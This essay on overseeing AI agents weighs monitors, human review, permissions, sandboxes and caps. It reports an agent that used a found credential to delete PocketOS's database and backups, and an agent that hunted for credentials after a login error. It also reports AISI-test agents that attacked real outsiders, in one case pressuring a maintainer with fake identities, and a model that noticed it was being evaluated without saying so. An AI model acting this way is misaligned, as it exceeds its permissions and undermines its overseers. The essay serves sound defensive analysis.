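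Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and its monitor misses 10% of errors in a standard test. If the agent's errors resemble those in the test, the monitor misses 10. If 20 of the agent's errors come from an assumption that the monitor shares, it misses all 20, along with 8 of the other 80. The miss rate is then 28%, and a test without errors from that shared assumption would not reveal it.

Having a model check itself can still be useful. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to assess its own conversations for harmful requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that others had missed. But it looks for misuse by users more than for an agent's mistakes, and the percentages leave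 out harms that both the model and the stronger classifier missed.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test whether the monitors cover every internal use of agents and deserve trust. Models can also sometimes evade monitors.

Rare errors are hard to test for even when nobody is hiding them. If one kind of mistake makes up 2% of an agent's dangerous actions, a random sample of 52 of those actions has a 35% chance of containing none. Ji and colleagues found a gap of this kind in auto mode, which missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions in clean-up tasks, where agents edited files directly because the usual command-line tool was unavailable.

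A stricter monitor would catch more but also raise more false alarms. The first pass of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second pass cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Over 10,000 harmless actions, that means 40 blocks instead of 850. OpenAI made a similar choice for its automatic code reviewer, accepting a somewhat lower detection rate because people bypass checks that are slow or noisy.

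False alarms also make a monitor's activity hard to interpret. Vorwerck cites the roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto that included a block as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would block at least one action in about 10% of 26-action sessions, even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

Some errors have no agreed definition. Auto-review refused 99.3% of artificial attacks that tried to run hostile code or send data outside, but the rate dropped to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that Auto-review allowed the missed cases mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. Similarly, if the shop with the cracked kettle hasn't decided whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, a monitor has no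 correct answer to check against.

Auto mode would probably not flag that refund anyway, because it checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, not wrong answers. It would probably also have allowed the calculation that used only one fruit fly.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Some monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

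Anthropic is working on monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one model puts activations into words and another tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it.

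Training rewards the two models for an accurate reconstruction, but not explicitly for a faithful description. A description can therefore be plausible and still mislead the person or program relying on it. Lindsey reports that tools of this type already support monitors in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring more generally, and describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

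### Which actions to leave to the agent

Automated monitors are most useful when the danger is visible in the action itself. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but was about to grant full administrative control. An organisation can reasonably leave such checks to software if a missed error would also be easy to undo. Editing a separate copy of the code meets both conditions. An email to a customer often meets neither, because it may contain a false statement that looks harmless and nobody can unsend it. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health, two other companies that Vorwerck interviewed, keep some or all messages to other people out of auto mode.

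A change to a production system can do great damage before anyone reverses it, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes of this kind themselves. Its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a person can review an action in addition to the classifier, and the risk that remains after the classifier's check may justify the extra effort.

Each of the payments company's 150 riskiest payments carries an expected loss of $240. A monitor that stops 83% of the errors reduces that to $40.80. A person who catches 60% of the remaining errors saves another $24.48, and the review costs $4, including the delay. On each of the other 850 payments, the monitor leaves only about 80 cents of expected loss, so a review would cost more than it saves. Reviewing the risky payments would also lose money if the reviewer were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught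 5% of the commands that the classifier had allowed. At that rate, a $4 review would save about $2.

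## When the agent prepares and a person decides

An employee who reviews the payments company's 150 riskiest payments may approve them without checking if each one arrives ready to send. Under prepare-and-decide, the agent would stop earlier, after collecting the invoice, the contract and the delivery record, and the employee would decide whether to pay, how much and to which account. The employee's actual share of the decision depends on what the agent hands over.

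### What the person receives

In the simplest version, the agent writes a draft for a person to edit. When the customer complains about the cracked kettle, the agent reads the order and drafts a reply, and an employee corrects it and sends it. The employee must judge whether each statement is true and whether the shop wants to keep the promises in it. Omissions are probably harder to catch than incorrect statements, because the employee can see a wrong date in the draft but has to think of a missing replacement offer unprompted.

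With a shortlist, the agent searches many options and shows the person a few. A manager who needs a packaging supplier might have the agent go through 200 firms and present three. The manager picks one of the three and never sees the other 197. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026), a theoretical paper on shopping assistants, treats the list's length as a trade-off. A longer list is more likely to contain something the user really wants, but takes longer to examine. If each firm has an independent 30% chance of suiting the manager, a list of three has a 66% chance of including a suitable one. A list of six has an 88% chance and takes twice as long to read.

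A person can also approve a plan before the agent carries it out. The agent studies the task, lists the steps it intends to take and waits. The person judges the method and scope, then approves the plan, changes it or sends it back. After approval, the agent works alone. In the biology laboratory, the person would have seen the shortcut before the agent calculated anything if the plan had specified measuring the speed of a single fly, but not if it had listed only "calculate the average speed". An agent can also depart from an approved plan.

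A recommendation with evidence is a proposed answer together with the material it is based on. The agent recommends refunding the $80 and attaches the order date, the delivery date and the wording of the policy. The employee judges whether the evidence supports the recommendation and whether anything important is missing.

Finally, the person can make a decision before the agent checks it. The employee reads the complaint, decides on a refund and records the reason. The agent then compares the decision with the policy and points out anything that doesn't fit, and the employee chooses whether to change the decision. The main purpose is to improve the decision. The process takes at least as long as working without the agent, so it saves labour only if it replaces a second human reviewer.

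People seem more comfortable letting AI prepare a decision than letting it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants chose among three AI advisers for a series of hypothetical tasks. They declined all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

### When preparation saves time

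Preparation saves a person's time only if

t_instruct + t_check + t_correct < t_do,

where t_do is the time the person would need without the agent, and t_correct is an average over good and bad drafts. Suppose an employee needs ten minutes to write a reply to a customer. Instructing the agent takes one minute, reading the draft takes two, and one draft in five needs eight minutes of repair. The average is 1 + 2 + 1.6, or 4.6 minutes, less than half the original time. Checking is quick because the reply contains few facts and the order record confirms all of them.

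Checking legal research takes much more work. *GANDR* (2026) describes how a lawyer who gets an answer from an AI assistant must verify each claim against the cited source, to see whether the source states the rule and supports the argument. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI to the lawyer is often negligible. Any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check by hand, because AI output has no dependable connection to reality and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court.

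Courts have punished lawyers who didn't check an AI's work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers for submitting citations that an AI had invented, and other US federal courts have since dealt with similar filings. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told judges that they didn't know an AI could fabricate information, or that they had thought it was something like a legal database. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of doing it. Sanctions don't make checking any faster, though. Other professions face similar consequences. University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025) cites the consultancy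 Deloitte, which partially refunded the Australian government for a report with mistakes that allegedly came from AI.

Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis, and Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that no new empirical evidence supports it. The argument also seems to omit the time a careful lawyer would spend reading cases before citing them, with or without an agent. Suppose a memo with 30 citations takes eight hours by hand: three to find the cases and write the text, and five to read the cases at ten minutes each. With an agent, the lawyer still spends five hours reading but could save most of the other three. If six of the 30 citations are wrong and each takes half an hour to replace, the replacements take three hours and cancel the saving. On this account, the saving depends mainly on the agent's error rate. A more accurate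 agent would restore it, but the lawyer would still spend five hours reading for as long as they have to confirm every citation.

*GANDR* cites older audits in which commercial legal tools that draw on a document collection hallucinated on 17% to 43% of queries, and general-purpose models on 58% to 88%. The paper proposes a system that attaches a verification result to each claim as it writes the answer. On a 185-item benchmark, this system beat every other system built on the same model, but the score doesn't show how much time a lawyer would save.

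A public defenders' office in New Jersey moved more of the work back to its lawyers. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that the office tried language models and found that they invented content, missed legal nuance and gave incomplete answers. The paper argues for software that retrieves existing documents instead of generating an answer. The lawyer then reads real sources from the start and doesn't have to look up invented cases, although the software can still miss relevant ones. The paper also cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI can reliably verify research.

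### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. People may pay more attention to plans, but the two percentages don't establish that.

A user may reject a plan because of any one of the many choices in it. If a plan contains 16 choices and the user has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will reject 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%, of plans, even if they examine each choice no more closely than a single command. The independence and the number 16 are assumptions, but the example shows that greater scrutiny isn't needed to explain the gap.

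Users may also reject plans that contain no errors. They may discover what they want only when they see a proposal, or send back a sound plan to add a detail. Rejecting a plan causes little disruption because the agent hasn't started work. Refusing a command in the middle of a task delays everything after it, and most single commands are harmless anyway. Anthropic didn't report whether the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users approved. Researchers could find out by planting flaws in plans, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

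Even so, the figures support asking about plans. In the example, one plan review produces on average as many rejections as about 13 prompts (0.39 ÷ 0.03), but interrupts the user only once. It also lets the user correct the agent before it builds on a wrong choice. Approving a plan gives little protection against dangerous commands that the plan doesn't mention, so an organisation still needs a check on those commands when the agent proposes them.

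### Formal and real authority

A person can approve every decision and still have little control over what is decided. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the boss learns this, he picks that project, overruling the subordinate if necessary. Otherwise, he does better to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because picking blindly could be much worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

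The model was written about people, but it also fits a manager who approves an agent's proposals. Suppose the manager learns enough to judge 20% of cases independently, and the agent has a proposal in 90%. The manager decides 20% of the cases, the agent in effect decides another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. Rubber-stamping is a reasonable response to ignorance, so telling the manager to be more careful won't change much; the manager needs fewer cases or more time for each. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate.

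When a manager approves the agent's recommendations without checking them, the company's loss depends on how closely the agent's aims match its own. If the agent's preferred option is worth 95% as much to the company as the best one, the company loses 5% of the best option's value in each such case, and if it's worth half as much, the company loses 50%. The EU's highest court dealt with a related question in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

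Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. If the shop's agent lets an employee choose between a replacement and a store credit, it has already ruled out a refund.

Some of that power belongs to the company that trained the model. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The training also changed which stakeholders the model favoured when it ranked their interests. An organisation can adjust its prompts, but according to Park it can't push the recommendations beyond the range that the vendor's training allows. Some of that rigidity is deliberate and protects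 users from harmful advice.

A recommendation can strongly influence the person who makes the decision. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring study in which people who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a biased AI recommended candidates, participants followed its preferences up to 90% of the time, even though they had full formal authority over their choices.

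### Why a reviewer may not make the effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager must put in effort to acquire information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to study how hard a person will work alongside an AI. The person chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability of finding the best option. The AI finds it with probability E without extra effort. As E rises, the person gains less from working and so puts in less effort, a danger the paper describes as falling "asleep at the wheel".

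A simple version of their model shows that a mediocre AI can make results worse. Assume that the person and the organisation want the same outcome, that effort costs e²/2, and that a good outcome is worth 0.8 to the person. The person's best effort is then e = 0.8(1 − E), and the probability that at least one of them finds the best option is

e + (1 − e)E.

Without the AI, the person succeeds 80% of the time. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the person's effort drops to 0.4 and the pair succeeds only 70% of the time. The pair does better than the person alone only when the AI's success rate exceeds 75%. When the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the pair succeeds about 91% of the time, almost entirely because of the AI.

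If the person and the organisation want somewhat different things, the person works harder when they have the final say, because their findings can then override the AI's choice. Suppose the AI's preferred option is worth half as much to the person as their own, and the AI succeeds half the time. The person's effort is then 0.6 with the final say and 0.4 without it. This is a reason to let the person decide rather than the agent, but only if the organisation gains more from the extra effort than it loses when the person follows their own preferences. Athey and colleagues also find conditions in which an organisation does best with a less reliable AI, or with one whose proposals its employees dislike.

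In the basic model, the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing. A real agent can present a wrong answer confidently, which would make low effort more harmful than these numbers indicate. The model also assumes that people choose rationally how much effort to make.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use a similar idea to explain why people accept advice that they could improve on. A person who is right with probability P_H, and who knows that the AI is right with probability P_AI, gains by accepting its answer whenever

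P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(g + l).

Here c is the cost of the effort needed to work out the answer, g is the person's reward for being right, and l is their penalty for being wrong. Suppose an employee would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If c is $1 and g + l is $5, the threshold is 70%, so the employee accepts the AI's answer. The organisation loses ten percentage points of accuracy although the employee hasn't misjudged anything. If g + l rises to $20, the threshold becomes 85% and the employee does the work.

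Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could change this behaviour. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence for solving the image correctly themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence available only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same in all three groups.

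| Payment | AI answers accepted without solving | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people outperform the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Fixed bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

The fixed bonus almost eliminated passive acceptance but slightly reduced accuracy. To collect it, many participants chose to solve an image and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. The rate of such submissions was 45% with the fixed bonus and 17% without one. An organisation that measures how often its reviewers choose to decide independently could therefore record a large improvement without any gain in accuracy.

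The targeted bonus improved accuracy mainly where human judgement was useful. It also slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with ordinary pay. The bonus would therefore be a poor choice for sorting pictures, but it could be a good one for decisions about large payments, where a wrong decision does far more harm than a slow one. It also requires a confidence score that reflects the AI's real accuracy, which many agents may not have.

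### Physicians with faulty advice

Physicians have expertise and a professional duty to use it, so they provide a harder test of whether people defer to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the participants, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

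Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval: 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, the errors lowered its scores on the other three by about 28 points on average.

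The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse faulty advice is than good advice, but not whether the physicians would have done better alone. It was also small, and an AI that makes serious errors in half its cases is unusual.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a second trial. 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues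 scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The cues showed physicians which cases to check more closely, but wouldn't help with an error that all three rating models missed.

Another possible remedy is to have the physician judge first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial with 70 US physicians in which judging first didn't produce better diagnoses than seeing the AI's analysis first. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 85%, those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between the two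 AI groups. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better.

The AI in this trial scored 87% on its own, so deferring to it did little harm. If its advice had been as faulty as in the Pakistani trial, seeing it first could have done much more harm. An organisation that doesn't know how reliable its agent is has more reason to pay for a person to form a judgement before seeing the agent's advice.

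Everett and colleagues also found that the AI deferred to the physicians. In a sample of cases where the AI answered first, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time. When the physician answered first and the AI could see the answers, this rose to 48%. The AI's second opinion would be independent only if it produced its analysis before receiving the physician's.

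### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of this evidence is about recommendations.

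The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% at recognising birds and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

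Most of those systems predate generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for and analyse newer experiments. They found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The human checks on the agents' work were small, and the experiments differ widely.

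If an agent is more accurate than the people who would overrule it, prepare-and-decide may therefore lower average accuracy, so the organisation needs another reason to keep a person in charge. The person may have information the agent lacks, or the worst errors may do so much harm that average accuracy is the wrong measure. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a case in which the person helped. An algorithm suggested how much stock to order, a language model revised the suggestion, and a person made the final choice. This arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, one without the person and one without the language model.

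Less skilled people may gain more from an agent's preparation. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and they helped much less when the model's output was biased. The physicians who gained most may therefore also be the least able to tell when a list is wrong.

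The division of work seems to matter too. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned parts in advance, too few to establish a benefit. The 2026 result is a correlation across experiments and may have other causes. Still, it gives some support to having the agent gather records while a person judges intent, instead of having both produce a complete answer and asking the person to choose.

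### Giving the person a real choice

An organisation can make a person's decisions more meaningful by asking for fewer, larger ones. A plan groups related choices, and a reviewer can give each of ten plans more attention than each of several hundred prompts. But a decision can also become too large. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Reviewers find fewer defects in large changes, so a team might do better to approve the plan in the evening and receive the result in several smaller parts.

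The person also needs to see alternatives. The manager choosing a supplier could ask for the criteria the agent used and a few of the firms it rejected. If one of those is plainly better than the three on the list, the manager has reason to doubt the agent's rejection of the other 194 as well. Few studies have measured how showing rejected options affects the final decision, so the case for showing them rests mostly on theory and on evidence of how strongly recommendations sway people.

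Sources should accompany the claims that depend on them, as the dates and the policy do in the kettle example. An explanation written by the agent is a weaker substitute, and the evidence on explanations is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved joint performance. It counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation.

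Overruling the agent takes time and authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds competence and information, and requires a practical ability to refuse, which a rule on paper doesn't guarantee. If an employee has to justify every refusal to a manager but can approve with one click, the company is encouraging approval. It could instead ask for a short reason for either decision, and leave enough time for a call to the supplier. These changes won't be enough if the agent's advice is bad. The physicians in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and were completely free to ignore the AI, but its errors still lowered their scores.

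## Limiting what an agent is able to do

If an agent can't delete a database, nobody has to watch for attempts to do so. This kind of restriction works equally well when the reviewer is tired, absent or mistaken. But it blocks useful actions along with harmful ones.

### Permissions and tools

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for a credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. The credential was created for adding and removing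 web domains, but it also authorised the deletion of live data.

Under the principle of least privilege, each user, program and credential gets only the permissions its task requires. If the credential had covered only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion. The agent could still have removed the domains and taken websites offline, because least privilege limits how far an error can spread but doesn't prevent errors within that range. It also takes work to apply, because someone has to find out what each task needs. The agent gets stuck when a task needs a new permission, and some services don't offer narrow permissions.

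An agent with read-only access can look things up but can't change them, so a person or another program has to make any changes. The agent can still misreport what it finds, and if it also has an email tool, it can send customer records to the wrong person.

The shop could also restrict the agent by replacing its general payment tool with a narrow one that accepts only an order number, looks up what the customer paid and returns that sum to the original card. The agent could still refund the wrong order, but couldn't choose the amount or the recipient. A programmer would have to build the tool, and an employee would have to help any customer whose card had expired. Some repetitive work may not need an agent at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from allied countries, recommends considering lower-risk alternatives,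 including dropping tasks of little value.

### Sandboxes, copies and undo

An agent in a sandbox usually has limited access to files and networks, and can damage the sandbox without affecting anything else. Errors can still get out if a person publishes faulty code from the sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

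An organisation can also let the agent change a copy of its data and have a person transfer the changes to the original. This staging step takes time, and a careless reviewer can transfer a harmful change. With undo, the agent changes the original and the organisation keeps an earlier version to restore. Neither method can take back information that the agent has already sent to someone else.

Undoing an agent's actions also fails if the agent can delete the backups. Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted both. According to Botcrawl, the company had to start from a three-month-old backup and rebuild customer records from payment histories, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

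### Waiting periods and caps

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, and Botcrawl adds that deletions requested by programs are now delayed too. A waiting period prevents harm only if someone notices the error in time. A company will probably notice within minutes that its whole database is missing, but may not notice a wrong payment for weeks.

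Even so, a delay can be valuable. In the payments example, monitoring costs $34.50 a payment, including losses, because the company recovers only 30% of the loss from the errors it detects. Suppose the company holds each payment for a day, at a cost of $1, and monitoring detects the same half of the errors before the money leaves. The total falls to $0.50 + $1 + $40 × 0.5, or $21.50. That is close to the $20 cost of full human review and uses none of the 50 reviewer hours. If only half of the detections come within the day, the total is $28.50.

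Caps limit the damage from errors that nobody notices at first. The shop's $100 limit on a single refund still allows the agent to pay out $20,000 over 200 refunds in a day. A daily cap of $10,000 would halve that worst case and still cover the usual valid refunds, which total $8,000 a day if they average $40. But if 300 customers have valid claims after a holiday, the agent will reach the cap after about 250 of them and the rest will have to wait.

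Limiting how fast an agent can act gives people more time to respond. If an agent can issue no more than 25 refunds an hour, each of up to $100, a faulty one can pay out at most $5,000 in the two hours an employee might take to stop it.

The same idea applies to how much one command can affect. An agent at Anthropic tried to stop processes in about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier blocked the commands, but a limit of ten pods per command would have stopped the first step without anyone judging what the user wanted.

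### One database under three sets of rights

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 database tasks a week. Sixty are questions, such as how many customers ordered twice in May. Thirty are routine corrections, such as merging duplicate records, and ten are urgent changes, such as locking a stolen account. An employee paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to make a change by hand and one minute to check a change the agent made in a copy of the database.

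| Agent's rights | Worst outcome | Tasks lost | Staff cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights | Deletes every record and any backup it can reach | None | $0 |
| Read-only | Discloses customer records, or misreports them | All 40 changes | $400 |
| Writes only to a copy | Discloses records, or makes a harmful change that an employee transfers | The 10 urgent changes; the 30 corrections wait for a check | $130 |

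All three arrangements allow the agent to disclose records. The shop could reduce that risk by removing names and addresses from the copy, but then the agent could no longer correct them.

If losing the database would cost $500,000, the copy is worth paying for even if the agent is unlikely to delete the database. The staff time costs $6,760 a year, over 5,200 tasks. Ignoring smaller errors and the cost of maintaining the copy, full rights are cheaper only if the agent deletes the database less than once in about 385,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the shop would need to see about 1.15 million tasks without a deletion, which would take more than 200 years. A good record so far is therefore weak evidence for giving the agent full rights.

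Read-only access costs $270 a week more in staff time than the copy, so it is the better choice only if the copy costs more than that to maintain or the shop doesn't trust its employees' checks. The copy also has to be separate from the original. PocketOS's agent was supposed to work in staging, but it found a credential that gave it access to the live data.

### How restrictions erode

People often widen an agent's permissions to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 48% of active command-line users let Claude Code run practically any command. Only 5% of users allowed every command outright. The other 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect because a Python program can delete files or send data. Since 49.5% of users had written a permission rule, about 97% of those who wrote one removed most of the protection. The share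 of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. Some of them may have done so only once, for something harmless. The 25% of interactive sessions that started with checks bypassed is a better measure of how much work was done without the protection of permission prompts.

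Narrow rules are safer, but users have to write more of them. A rule that allows code formatters leaves every other approval prompt in place, while one that allows Python removes most of them. An organisation can reduce the risk by making permissions expire. *Securing AI testing environments*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, recommends short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. That way, an agent can't use a permission months after someone granted it for an afternoon's work.

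An organisation can also prevent users from changing the setting. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends writing the limits as policies that the system enforces before an agent can act. But if only administrators can change the policies, they have to answer every request for an exception, and employees who wait too long may switch to a tool the organisation doesn't control.

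Agents also look for ways around limits. In an incident recorded in Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error and began searching files for other credentials, which resembles the start of the PocketOS case. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies on the security of AI coding tools. It finds that risk grows with the authority an agent holds, but that most defences rely on a model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on that authority among the unsolved research problems.

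### The UK test with an open internet connection

A permission can become more dangerous without being changed if the model using it becomes more capable. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But the agents had open access to the internet, partly so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

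In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its own model, Claude Mythos 5 (43 runs in total), and one to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (35 in total). In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

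The agents were already online, so they had no need to break out of the sandbox and none tried. The incident is therefore not evidence of how strong the sandbox was. The behaviour began on July 25, but monitoring did not catch it until July 28, when a general security alert exposed it. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

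AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of tests and reassessed how it designs them, and could resume most of its work. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, because faulty instructions had made some runs look impossible.

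The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, but such an instruction might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A network restriction stays in place regardless of what the model concludes about its targets.

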